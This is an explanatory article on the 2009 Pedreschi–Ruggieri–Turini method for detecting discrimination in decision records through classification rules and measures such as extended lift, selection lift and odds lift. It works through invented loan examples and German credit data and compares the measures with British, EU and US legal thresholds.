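# Measuring discrimination in decision records: the 2009 paper by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini

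## How decision records become rules about groups

Anti-discrimination law forbids lenders, employers, landlords and insurers from treating people worse because of traits such as race, sex or age. Evidence of a breach often comes from comparing how frequently decisions went against one group with how frequently they went against everybody else. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* proposes a way to make this comparison by computer. Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, computer scientists at the University of Pisa, presented the paper in April 2009 at the SIAM International Conference on Data Mining, a meeting on methods that search large files for recurring patterns. They aimed to calculate, from a file of past decisions, a precise figure for the discrimination that a given group suffered in a given context. In their example, the group is an ethnic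 minority, the context is a geographic area and the decision is the refusal of credit.

The 2009 paper builds on *Discrimination aware data mining* (2008), which the same three researchers wrote for KDD, another data mining conference. The earlier paper introduced the discriminatory classification rule, a pattern in the data that links membership of a protected group to a bad outcome. It also introduced the extended lift, which divides the group's denial rate by the average denial rate in the same context. At that point, the researchers were worried that a program trained on a bank's old decisions might learn old prejudices too. Deleting race or sex from the file would not prevent this, because other attributes can stand in for the deleted one.

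The classic example is redlining, the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods where a minority lives. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, the longer journal version of the 2008 work, give an example from New York. A lender puts 95% of the applicants from one neighbourhood in the bad credit class, against 25% in the city as a whole. The lender's file does not record race, but census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood is black. If applicants resemble residents, which a census cannot guarantee, 80 of every 100 applicants are black. Only 5 of the 100 are outside the bad class, so at least 75 of the 80 black applicants are in it. That is 93.75%, or 3.75 times the city's average.

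The 2009 paper extended this with a collection of measures, drawn from existing laws and regulations, and with tests of whether a gap could be due to chance. Pedreschi and colleagues also applied the measures to classifiers (programs that learn to predict decisions from past ones) and proposed a repair for those that consist of rules. They included the tests because, as Ruggieri and colleagues explain, statistical validation is customary in court, especially when a rule covers very few people.

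### Why overall averages are not enough

A lender may treat women and men alike across all its records and still make it extremely hard for older women to get a car loan. Ruggieri and colleagues use this case to argue that an auditor has to examine small subsets of the records as well as large ones.

Suppose 200 people apply for a car loan. Fifty are older women, the protected group. The lender denies 20 of these women and 30 of the other 150 applicants.

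| | Denied | Granted | Total | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 20 | 30 | 50 | p1 = 0.40 |
| Everyone else | 30 | 120 | 150 | p2 = 0.20 |
| All applicants | 50 | 150 | 200 | p = 0.25 |

An older woman in this context is twice as likely as anyone else to be denied a loan. These 200 applications might be part of a file of 2,000 for loans of every kind, with the lender denying exactly one in five applicants from each group in the other 1,800. If 450 of those 1,800 are older women, the lender denies 90 of them. The whole file then has 110 denials among 500 older women, or 22%, and 300 among 1,500 other applicants, or 20%. An auditor who looked only at the totals would see a gap of two percentage points and probably not investigate further.

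Once somebody suspects the car loans, they are easy to check with ordinary statistics. According to Ruggieri and colleagues, analysts had no support for finding the suspicious contexts in the first place. In a file with twenty attributes of four values each, an analyst can fix each attribute at one of its values or leave it open, which gives 5 to the power of 20 combinations, about 95 trillion. Almost all of them match nobody, but no one can tell by hand which ones are worth checking.

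### Records, rules, support and confidence

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini turn the file of decision records into rules. Each record describes one past case and contains the person's attributes and the decision, which a human or an automatic system may have made. An attribute with its value, such as "purpose = car", is an item, and each record contains exactly one item for every attribute. A context, B, is a set of items that picks out some of the records, here the applications for car loans. The protected group, A, is another set of items, here "female" and an age range. A classification rule, A, B → C, means that records matching A and B tend to have the decision C, here the denial of the benefit.

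How strong the tendency is, and how many cases lie behind it, are separate matters, and data miners have a number for each. Support is the share of all records in the file that match every part of the rule:

supp(A, B → C) = (records matching A, B and C) / (all records)

Confidence is the share of the records matching the conditions that also received the decision:

conf(A, B → C) = (records matching A, B and C) / (records matching A and B)

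In the invented file, the rule about older women and car loans has a support of 20 / 2,000, or 1%, and a confidence of 20 / 50, or 40%. The confidence of a rule about denial is a denial rate, here p1. Removing the protected group from the conditions leaves the base rule, B → C, whose confidence is 50 / 200, or 25%. This is p, the average denial rate for the context. The core of the method is comparing these two confidences, and the extended lift is the first divided by the second.

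A rule of this kind describes how past cases turned out. It does not imply that the lender had a policy about older women, or even noticed them. Ruggieri and colleagues write that a rule that mentions a protected group is only potentially discriminatory and does not by itself prove a discriminatory act.

### Who counts as protected

People may suffer discrimination for a combination of characteristics, none of which attracts it alone. For this reason, Ruggieri and colleagues think a list of single traits, such as female, foreign or over a certain age, is a flawed way to tell the program whom to watch, although it would be the simplest. Their humorous illustration is the superstition about a black cat crossing the road, since nobody fears cats, blackness or road-crossing as such. Their other examples include pregnant women, ethnic minorities in disadvantaged neighbourhoods and older people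 in weak economic conditions.

They therefore let the analyst list sets of items as well as single ones. In the redlining case the right entry is the pair "black" and "lives in this neighbourhood", since the neighbourhood on its own is not a protected trait. One condition applies to the list: if two sets are on it, their combination must be on it too, so an analyst who lists women and older people has automatically listed older women. The condition also has a technical use. It guarantees that the program can split the left-hand side of any rule in only one way, with the largest protected part going into A and the rest into B. (If there were two rival largest parts, their combination would be on the list as well, and it would be larger than either.)

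Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini tried out their methods on the German credit dataset, a public file of 1,000 bank account holders, each in a good or a bad credit class. Fairness Measures' *Datasets and Software for Detecting Algorithmic Discrimination*, an online catalogue, dates the file to 1994 and counts 20 attributes. They cover savings, employment, housing and credit history, the purpose, size and length of the loan, and personal details such as age. The authors read the bad class as the denial of credit. For the 2010 article they put four items on the protected list:

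- women who are not single;
- people older than about 52;
- people who are unemployed, or unskilled and non-resident;
- foreign workers.

The list depends partly on the law and partly on the file. Unemployment and lack of skill are not among the traits in the US statutes that the article cites. The file records sex and marital status in a single field, so the first item covers women who are not single instead of all women. The age limit of 52.6 years comes from dividing age into bands. *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of course slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany, lists this as one of the method's technical limits: continuous quantities such as age, income or an interest rate must be divided into bands before the mining starts. People aged 52 and 53 therefore fall into different groups, and a different cut could produce different rules.

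The size and length of the loan are among the attributes, so they can be included in the context B as if they were neutral facts about the applicant. Kanubala, Valera and Gupta object in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, a later case study on the same data, that loan terms are part of the lender's decision and may themselves be discriminatory. If a bank steers older women towards short loans and then treats everybody with a short loan alike, a comparison within the context "short loan" will show no discrimination.

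### Extracting the rules

Given the list of protected items, the program looks for frequent combinations of items. The analyst sets a minimum support, say 1% of the records, and a standard algorithm finds every set of items that appears in at least that share of them. The algorithm doesn't have to check all the trillions of possible sets, because adding an item to a set can never increase the number of records that match it. Once a set falls below the minimum, the algorithm can ignore every larger set that contains it.

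In the procedure that Ruggieri and colleagues describe, the program next forms the rules. It goes through the frequent sets in order of size. Whenever a set includes a decision, that decision becomes the right-hand side of a rule and the remaining items become its conditions. The program calculates the rule's confidence from two counts it already has, one for the full set and one for the set without the decision. It then separates the rules whose conditions include something from the protected list from all the others.

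The program then takes each rule in the first pile, splits its conditions into A and B, and pairs it with the base rule B → C from the second pile. The base rule is always in the second pile, because at least as many records match B and C as match A, B and C. In the running example, the program would pair "older women, car loan → denied", at 40%, with "car loan → denied", at 25%. It computes the chosen measure from each pair and flags the first rule if the result reaches α, a threshold the analyst has set.

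With the German data and a minimum support of 1%, Ruggieri and colleagues needed 38 seconds to form the rules and 13.5 seconds to check them on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. These times exclude finding the frequent sets. The output included 1.45 million rules about protected groups. Lowering the minimum to 0.3% raised that to 20 million, from a file of 1,000 people. Most of these rules must overlap heavily, describing the same few individuals in slightly different words. No auditor can read them all, and *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, published in 2012, accepts that time and cost limit auditors to the rules that rank highest on some measure.

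A high minimum support removes rules about small groups. In the invented file of 2,000, a minimum of 2% would remove the rule about older women, which has a support of 1%, and keep the base rule about car loans, which has a support of 2.5%. The auditor would learn that the lender denies a quarter of car loans, but not which applicants it denies. Small minorities are affected most. A group with only 15 members in the file cannot reach a support of 1% even if the lender denies every one of them.

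When there are only two possible decisions, the confidence of a rule excluded by the minimum support can be recovered from the rule about the other decision, if that rule meets the minimum. In the German data, among applicants who wanted a used car and had no checking account, 84.6% of the non-single women were in the good credit class, against 96.3% of all applicants. The corresponding rule about the bad class has a support of 0.2%, or two women in a file of 1,000, so a minimum of 1% excludes it. Ruggieri and colleagues recover its confidence by subtracting the good-class figures from 100%, which gives 15.4% for the non-single women against 3.7% for all applicants.

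A low minimum support lets in rules about small groups, which produce the most dramatic figures. One rule in the 2010 article concerns older people with large savings who had been in their jobs for between one and four years. There were only two such people among the 18 savers with similar time in work, and both were in the bad class, nine times the average rate for the 18. Another rule resembles the example of the older women and their car loans. All three non-single women over 52 who wanted to buy a used car were in the bad class, compared with 16.5% of everyone who wanted one, a ratio of just over six. The rule's support is 0.3%, and if one of the three women had been in the good class, the ratio would have dropped to about four.

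## The measures and how they relate

An auditor can compare a group's denial rate with rates other than the average for a context. The 2009 paper defines a family of measures as functions of a contingency table with four counts: how many members of the protected group the lender denied, how many it accepted, and the same two counts for other people. Hajian (2013) lists the formulas and credits them to the 2009 paper in *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining*, a doctoral thesis that Pedreschi co-supervised. Here are the measures for the 50 older women and 150 other people who applied for car loans.

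| Measure | Formula | Comparison group | Running example | Value under equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended lift | p1 / p | Everyone in the context | 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6 | 1 |
| Selection lift | p1 / p2 | Everyone outside the group | 0.40 / 0.20 = 2.0 | 1 |
| Contrasted lift | p1 / (rate of one other group) | The most favoured group | Depends on the group | 1 |
| Odds lift | [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p2 / (1 − p2)] | Everyone outside the group | 0.667 / 0.25 = 2.67 | 1 |
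| Difference | p1 − p2 | Everyone outside the group | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Extended difference | p1 − p | Everyone in the context | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0 |
| Selection-rate ratio | (1 − p1) / (1 − p2) | Everyone outside the group | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 | 1 |

### Reading the measures

An extended lift of 1.6 means that older women's denial rate is 1.6 times the average for all car loan applicants, including the older women themselves. The selection lift compares their rate with that of the other 150 applicants only, which raises the figure to 2.0.

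The odds of denial are denials divided by acceptances. The lender denies two older women for every three it accepts, and one other applicant for every four it accepts. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.67. An older woman is twice as likely as another applicant to be denied, not 2.67 times as likely, though people often misread odds ratios that way.

The difference of 0.20 is easier to convert into a number of people. Out of every 100 older women, the lender denies 20 more than it would at everyone else's rate. There are 50 older women, so the difference amounts to ten more denied loans.

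The contrasted lift is useful when a field has several values. Suppose the lender's file kept sex and age band in one field, as the German file does with sex and marital status, and that the other 150 applicants were 50 older men (12 denied), 50 younger women (13 denied) and 50 younger men (5 denied). Younger men have the lowest denial rate, 10%, so the contrasted lift for older women is 0.40 / 0.10, or 4.0. The selection lift is only 2.0 because it combines younger men with two groups that were denied much more often.

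Hajian's definition uses the lowest nonzero rate for comparison, because division by zero is undefined. As a result, the contrasted lift can fall when a disparity grows. If the lender had denied no younger men and 15 people in each of the other two groups, the comparison rate would be 30% and the contrasted lift would fall to 1.33, even though the gap between older women and younger men would be wider than before. An auditor who uses this measure has to look separately for groups with no denials.

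### The threshold α and the two decisions

Ruggieri and colleagues call a rule α-discriminatory if its extended lift is at least α, and α-protective if it is lower. Their example uses α = 3. Among applicants whose savings were unknown, 27% of the non-single women were in the bad credit class, against 17.8% of all applicants in that group. The rule about these women has an extended lift of 1.52, so it is α-protective. The rule about older women who wanted a used car has an extended lift of just over six, so it is α-discriminatory. There is no mathematical reason to choose 3 over another value. Hajian ran experiments with thresholds between 1.2 and 1.7, and at 1.2 the rule about unknown savings would also be α-discriminatory.

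An analyst can apply the same definition to any of the other measures, as Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini point out in a 2013 chapter of *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society*, edited by Custers, Calders and colleagues. But the analyst has to choose α separately for each measure, because the same value can give different results. With α at 1.8, the older women's car loans would be α-protective by extended lift (1.6) but α-discriminatory by selection lift (2.0). Low values of the selection-rate ratio suggest discrimination, so the analyst flags any value below a minimum, such as the 0.8 set by the US four-fifths rule.

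The ratios also depend on which decision the analyst puts in the rule. For the non-single women in the German data who wanted a used car and had no checking account, the rule about good credit has an extended lift of 0.88 (84.6% against 96.3%). This looks like a mild shortfall, and a search for values above 1 would miss it. The rule about bad credit has an extended lift of 4.15 (15.4% against 3.7%). The gap is 11.7 percentage points for both rules, but it is much larger relative to 3.7% than to 96.3%.

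Ruggieri and colleagues respond with a stricter definition for files with two possible decisions. If a rule has confidence γ and its base rule has confidence δ, the extended lift of the opposite rule is (1 − γ) / (1 − δ). The program takes the larger of the two lifts, and if this reaches α, the rule is *strongly* α-discriminatory. The change had a large effect in the German data, where, at a minimum support of 1%, most of the strongly α-discriminatory rules were rules about good credit whose opposites showed the disadvantage. A drawback is that the opposite rule may describe very few people, as with the figure of 4.15, which depends on two women.

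The odds lift does not have this problem. If an analyst computes it for acceptances instead of denials, the result for the older women is 0.375, the reciprocal of the 2.67 for denials. The difference changes sign, from 0.20 to −0.20. The selection lift for denials is 2, but its counterpart for acceptances, the selection-rate ratio, is 0.75 rather than the reciprocal, 0.5.

### How group size limits the extended lift

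Because the protected group contributes to the average, a large group pulls the average towards its own denial rate. Let w be the group's share of the context, 0.25 in the running example. The average is then a weighted one:

p = w × p1 + (1 − w) × p2

Dividing both sides by p2, and writing s for the selection lift p1 / p2, gives

p / p2 = ws + 1 − w

The extended lift is p1 / p, which is s divided by this quantity:

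extended lift = s / (ws + 1 − w)

For the older women this is 2 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 1.6, as before. If the lender treated them ever worse relative to everyone else, s would grow without limit, but the extended lift would only approach 1 / w, which is 4 here.

| Protected share of the context (w) | Extended lift when s = 2 | Extended lift when s = 5 | Ceiling (1 / w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.90 | 4.17 | 20 |
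| 25% | 1.60 | 2.50 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

In the bottom row, a lender that denies the protected group five times as often as everyone else gets an extended lift of 1.19, which is below even the lowest of Hajian's thresholds. With α = 3, a group that makes up more than a third of a context cannot be flagged, however often the lender denies it.

Ruggieri and colleagues also calculate the extended lift as the group's share of the denials divided by its share of the applicants. Older women account for 20 of the 50 denials, or 40%, and for 25% of the applicants, so their extended lift is again 40 / 25 = 1.6. This formula makes the ceiling of 1 / w easier to see, because a group can't account for more than 100% of the denials.

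The extended lift also cannot exceed 1 / p, because a denial rate cannot exceed 100%. If a lender turns down half of all applicants, the maximum is 2. Both limits apply to the German rules about very small groups. The extended lift of 9 for the two older savers is 18 / 2, and the 6.06 for the three older women who wanted a used car is 1 / 0.165. Neither value could have been higher, and a larger group in the savers' context could not have reached 9.

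An extended lift is therefore hard to interpret without the group's share of applicants. In the 2013 chapter for Custers and colleagues, the Pisa researchers report that 13 of 47 female foreign workers who wanted a loan for a new car were denied one, or 27.7%, against 17.5% of everyone who wanted such a loan, which gives an extended lift of 1.58. The women's selection lift would be about 1.85 if they were a fifth of these applicants and about 3.8 if they were half.

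One practical advantage of the extended lift is that the program can calculate it whenever the lender has denied anybody in the context. The selection lift requires at least one denial outside the protected group, and the odds lift requires that as well as at least one acceptance inside the group. The pattern for the two savers is about as one-sided as a file can contain, but neither of these lifts can be calculated for it because nobody outside the group was denied.

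### When the odds lift is close to the selection lift

Rearranging the formula for the odds lift gives

odds lift = (p1 / p2) / [(1 − p1) / (1 − p2)] = selection lift / selection-rate ratio

For the older women, the odds lift is 2.0 / 0.75, or 2.67. When denials are rare, nearly everyone in both groups gets the loan, so the selection-rate ratio is close to 1 and the odds lift is close to the selection lift. At denial rates of 4% and 2%, the selection lift is 2.0 and the odds lift is 2.04. At 80% and 40%, the selection lift is still 2.0, but the odds lift is 6.0. An analyst can therefore treat the two as interchangeable for a lender that accepts almost everyone, but not for an employer that rejects most candidates.

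Analysts use odds, even though they are easy to misread, partly because they fit logistic regression, a common method for studying yes-or-no decisions. Logistic regression estimates how much each attribute shifts the odds of an outcome, and its results convert directly into odds ratios. In *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, Žliobaitė (2015) attributes the popularity of odds ratios in the natural and social sciences to this connection.

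### The same direction, but different sizes

The average denial rate p is a weighted average of p1 and p2, so it lies between them. If the protected group's rate is higher than everyone else's, it is also higher than the average. The extended, selection and odds lifts are then all above 1, both differences are above 0, and the selection-rate ratio is below 1. In their 2012 study of ranked rules, Pedreschi and colleagues credit the 2009 paper with showing that the three lifts reach 1 together. An auditor who only wants to know whether a group did worse can use any of these measures.

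The contrasted lift is an exception because it leaves out most of the context. In the example with four groups, the lender denied 24% of older men and 25.3% of everyone else, so the selection lift for older men is 0.95. Their contrasted lift is 2.4 because it compares them only with younger men, 10% of whom were denied.

Agreement about direction does not extend to size. Take two invented contexts from one lender's file:

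| | p1 | p2 | Selection lift | Odds lift | Difference | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Business loans | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The mortgages are much worse than the business loans by selection lift, but the business loans are worse by every other measure in the table. The lender denies protected mortgage applicants four times as often as others, but 96 out of 100 of them still get a mortgage. For business loans, the ratio of denials is modest, but the denial rate is 30 percentage points higher for protected applicants, who are a quarter as likely as others to get a loan.

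In the 2013 chapter, the Pisa researchers write that no measure is superior to the others and that choosing one implies a moral criterion for how bad a discriminatory act is. The 2012 study found that the choice also affects which rules appear at the top of an auditor's list.

### Žliobaitė's comparison

Žliobaitė advised against using ratios at all. In the 2015 survey, Žliobaitė tested six measures on artificial data, where the amount of discrimination was known in advance. Each test gave 10,000 imaginary people random scores and random group membership. To add 50% discrimination, for example, the procedure reassigned group membership within a random half of the people so that the highest scorers were in the favoured group. The people with the highest scores overall then received the positive decision. Žliobaitė averaged the results over 100 runs and varied both the size of the protected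 group and the share of positive decisions.

The ratios often misstated the amount of discrimination Žliobaitė had put into the data. The odds ratio and the ratio of acceptance rates were very sensitive to unequal group sizes and to a high or low share of positive decisions. A version of the extended lift that uses acceptance rates was steadier, but could greatly exaggerate discrimination when 90% or 10% of decisions were positive. The plain difference stayed near zero when 90% of people were in the protected group and 90% of decisions were positive, even when discrimination was near its maximum.

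That last result follows from the counts. Among 1,000 such applicants, 900 belong to the protected group and the lender denies 100. If all 100 denials fall on the protected group, its denial rate is 11.1% and everyone else's is zero. The difference is then 0.11, the highest possible with these counts. The survey's preferred measure, the normalized difference, corrects for this by dividing p1 − p2 by the largest value that difference can take given w and p, which is the smaller of p / w and (1 − p) / (1 − w). Here the result is 1, the maximum. In the running example the divisor is 1 because the lender denied as many people as there are older women, so the normalized difference and the plain difference are both 0.20.

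The test favoured the normalized difference from the start, because Žliobaitė defined full discrimination as the most one-sided outcome possible, and the normalized difference measures how close a file comes to that outcome. Someone who cares about individual chances could reasonably prefer a ratio. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are in the protected group, and the lender accepts 80 of them and 20 of the others. Equal treatment would have meant accepting 90 and 10, so only ten loans went to the other group instead of the protected group, and the normalized difference is a low 0.11. But a protected applicant has an 8.9% chance of acceptance, against 20% for everyone else, a gap that the selection-rate ratio of 0.44 describes accurately.

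The survey also recommends dividing people into groups with similar qualifications before applying any of these measures. The context B in the 2009 method can provide some of this grouping if the file records the relevant qualifications.

"Slift" refers to different measures in these works. In Hajian's thesis, plain "slift" is the selection lift, p1 / p2. With a subscript d it is the difference, p1 − p2, and with a subscript c it is the selection-rate ratio. Žliobaitė also writes "sliftd" for the difference but uses plain "slift" for the ratio of acceptance rates. If a later author drops the subscript, "slift" for the older women's car loans could be 2.0, 0.20 or 0.75.

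## How the measures compare with legal thresholds

The 2009 paper's measures have counterparts in anti-discrimination law. In their 2012 study of ranked rules, Pedreschi and colleagues trace the difference, p1 − p2, to a British statute, the selection lift to the EU Court of Justice, and the selection-rate ratio to US laws and courts. They note that legal researchers have often used the odds ratio. They consider it legally critical whether a group is compared with everyone else or with the average, but they name no law or court that uses the average. The measures match the law only loosely in Britain and the EU, and more closely in the United States, where a federal guideline specifies a number.

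### British and European law

Under Britain's Sex Discrimination Act 1975, a requirement that an employer or lender applied equally to both sexes was discriminatory if the proportion of women who could comply with it was "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men, unless the employer or lender could justify it. Parliament did not specify how much smaller the proportion had to be, or whether to compare the two proportions by subtraction or division. If 5% of women and 10% of men can meet a height requirement, the difference is only five percentage points, but women are half as likely as men to qualify. A court could call the women's proportion considerably smaller based on the ratio but hesitate based on the difference.

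The 1975 test also concerned people's ability to meet a particular requirement, whereas a decision record contains only the outcome. If a lender gives car loans only to full-time workers, the legal test compares the share of women who work full time with the share of men who do. The denial rates p1 and p2 combine the effect of that requirement with every other reason for a refusal. Another part of the Act is closer to the 2009 method. It required the women and men being compared to be in the same circumstances, or in circumstances that were not materially different. The context B partly meets this condition by limiting the comparison to people who share certain characteristics.

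Parliament later changed the wording, at first for employment and a few other areas. The new test was whether a "provision, criterion or practice" put women at "a particular disadvantage" compared with men. The Equality Act 2010, which replaced the 1975 Act in Great Britain, applies the same test to sex, race, age and several other traits. An employer or lender can defend the practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Claimants still use statistics, but they no longer have to show that one proportion is considerably smaller than another.

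Britain took the phrase "particular disadvantage" from EU directives, which set no number either, and the EU Court of Justice has not committed itself to the risk ratio. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the court considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The judges thought that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women met it, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. The difference is 8.5 percentage points and the selection-rate ratio is 0.89. The selection lift, which compares the 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men who did not meet the condition, is 1.38. With α at 1.2, an analyst using the selection lift would have flagged this gap, although the court did not find it considerable on its face.

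### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four US federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover hiring tests and other ways of choosing employees. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

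In the running example, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.80. If the lender had denied 18 of the 50 older women instead of 20, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the lender would have passed. The comparison is only an analogy, because the guidelines concern employment rather than credit and do not list age among their groups.

Comparing with the group that has the highest acceptance rate can also change the result. Suppose again that the other 150 applicants are older men, younger women and younger men, and that the lender accepts 90% of the younger men. If it denied 17 older women, their acceptance rate would be 66%. That is 0.825 of the 80% rate for everyone else, which passes the rule, but only 0.73 of the rate for younger men, which fails it. The selection-rate ratio in the 2009 paper's family of measures compares a group with everyone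 else, so it can miss violations of the rule as the agencies wrote it.

The 80% figure is not a legal limit. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work. According to the EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, the commission can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The guidelines, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), also allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact in some circumstances.

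### Why no single α reproduces the rule

An auditor might hope to find a value of α that makes the selection lift flag exactly the contexts that fail the four-fifths rule. No such value exists, because the selection lift compares denials and the rule compares acceptances. A context fails the rule when

(1 − p1) / (1 − p2) < 0.8

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p2 and rearranging gives

p1 > 0.2 + 0.8 × p2

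Dividing by p2 turns the left-hand side into the selection lift:

p1 / p2 > 0.8 + 0.2 / p2

The boundary therefore depends on how often the lender or employer turns down everyone else.

| Denial rate for everyone else (p2) | Protected group's denial rate at the boundary | Selection lift at the boundary | Difference at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.216 | 10.8 | 0.196 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
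| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.04 |

With α at 1.8, the selection lift matches the rule only where p2 is 20%, as it is for the car loans. Even then, a lift of exactly 1.8 would be flagged but would pass the rule. The same α flags some contexts that pass the rule where denials are rarer, and misses some that fail it where denials are more common.

In a hypothetical example, a bus company receives driver applications from 500 members of a protected group and 500 other people. After a background check, it rejects 50 of the protected applicants and 10 of the others. The selection lift is 10% / 2%, or 5.0, so the rule about these applicants is α-discriminatory at α = 3. The selection-rate ratio is 90% / 98%, or 0.92, so the company passes the four-fifths rule. It would fail only if it rejected more than 108 of the protected applicants.

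Two more groups of 500 apply to the same company's management scheme, which has few places. The company rejects 450 of the protected applicants and 400 of the others. The selection lift is only 1.125, but the selection-rate ratio is 10% / 20%, or 0.50. An α of 1.1 would be low enough to flag the scheme, but it would also flag a context where the company rejected 2.2% of one group and 2% of the other, a gap few people would take to court.

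The difference matches the rule somewhat more closely. Its boundary is never above 0.20, so any gap of more than 20 percentage points fails the four-fifths rule, but a smaller gap may pass or fail. The extended lift is harder to convert because its boundary also depends on the protected group's share of the context. When p2 is 20%, the boundary is 1.5 if the group makes up a quarter of the applicants and 1.29 if it makes up half.

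The four-fifths rule is lenient towards a lender that accepts nearly everyone and strict towards an employer that accepts few people. Whether that is sensible depends on the decision. Most applicants for a rare opportunity are turned away, but someone denied a bank account that almost everyone can get may have good reason to care about the ratio of denials.

### Which rules an auditor sees first

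In the 2012 study, Pedreschi and colleagues extracted rules with a minimum support of 2%, or 20 people, from the German credit data. They ranked the rules by each measure, kept the top 1,000 from each ranking and compared the lists.

The selection lifts in the top 1,000 by that measure ranged from 2.10 to 9.52. The table gives the highest selection lift an auditor would miss by ranking on another measure, and the lowest they would have to read through.

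| Measure used for the ranking | Highest selection lift missed | Lowest selection lift included |
|---|---|---|
| Odds lift | 2.48 | 1.52 |
| Difference | 6.26 | 1.40 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 7.77 | 1.24 |
| Extended lift | 9.52 | 1.31 |

The odds lift is a decent substitute for the selection lift, since the rules it missed were near the bottom of the selection lift's list. The extended lift missed the top rule on that list, which had a selection lift of 9.52. The lowest extended lift in that measure's own top 1,000 was 1.234. By the formula that links the two lifts, a rule with a selection lift of 9.52 can have an extended lift that low only if the protected group makes up at least 79% of the context.

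Of all the pairs of measures, selection lift and selection-rate ratio produced lists with the fewest rules in common, and each list omitted rules that the other included. An auditor who ranked by selection lift would miss a rule with a selection-rate ratio of 0.43, meaning that members of the protected group were less than half as likely as others to get credit. Lowering the minimum support further reduced the overlap between the lists. The rules that appeared in both lists were not consistently ranked in the same order.

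Pedreschi and colleagues concluded that EU and US law would lead auditors to look at different rules. However, their background section links the selection lift to the EU and the selection-rate ratio to the United States, while their conclusion reverses the pairing. The text of the US four-fifths rule supports the background section. Neither the EU directives nor *Seymour-Smith* requires the selection lift, so the small overlap between the rules is better evidence that the two formulas differ than that the two legal systems do.

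The 80% threshold would not have shortened the auditor's reading list much either. The rule ranked 1,000th by selection-rate ratio had a ratio of 0.746, so all 1,000 rules on that list would fail a four-fifths test against everyone else.

### Contextual law and prima facie evidence

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell object to using any fixed threshold in EU law. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), they examine judgments of the EU Court of Justice and national courts and find no consistent standard for which groups to compare, how large a gap must be or what evidence is enough. Judges have often relied on common sense instead of statistics. Wachter and colleagues regard much of this flexibility as deliberate, because the same gap can be trivial in one setting and serious in another. In their view, a programmer who builds a single threshold into a system is making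 a decision that EU law leaves to judges.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell still want courts to have statistics, and they propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. Within each set of comparable applicants, it compares a group's share of those refused with its share of those accepted. For example, older women account for 40% of the denied car loans and 20% of the granted ones. The measure would give a judge these figures without classifying the gap as legal or illegal.

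Pedreschi and colleagues are less opposed to this than their thresholds might suggest. They describe the top-ranked rules as only prima facie evidence, which is enough to call for an answer but which the other side can rebut. An analyst still has to check each rule by hand for legal relevance. This answers the charge that the program replaces the judge, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about context. The program has to rank the rules before anybody reads them, and the 2012 results show how much the choice of formula affects what the analyst reads.

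A rule may be incomplete even as prima facie evidence. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes how a US employment case proceeds. The worker must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

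A classification rule can reveal a disparity without identifying the practice that caused it. The workers in *Wards Cove* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, had a similar problem. They relied on the high percentage of nonwhite workers in cannery jobs and the low percentage in other jobs, but the Supreme Court held that they had to identify the specific practices responsible. If a similar standard applied to the car loans, the older women would have to find out whether the denials came from, say, a minimum income requirement or a loan officer's discretion.

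### US law since April 2025

The US government now opposes disparate-impact liability, which makes an organization liable for an unjustified practice that falls more heavily on one group, even without proof of intent. In Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". He directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority, including under Title VII, and to review pending credit and housing cases that relied on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law on discrimination by recipients of federal funds.

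Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an executive order cannot repeal it. The Office of Legal Counsel instead argued for a narrower reading of the statute in its opinion of June 9, 2026. It concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. In its view, a disparity should matter only as a way of detecting intentional discrimination, and courts should presume that employers' selection procedures are job-related. A ratio of 0.75 would then count for much less than under the guidelines.

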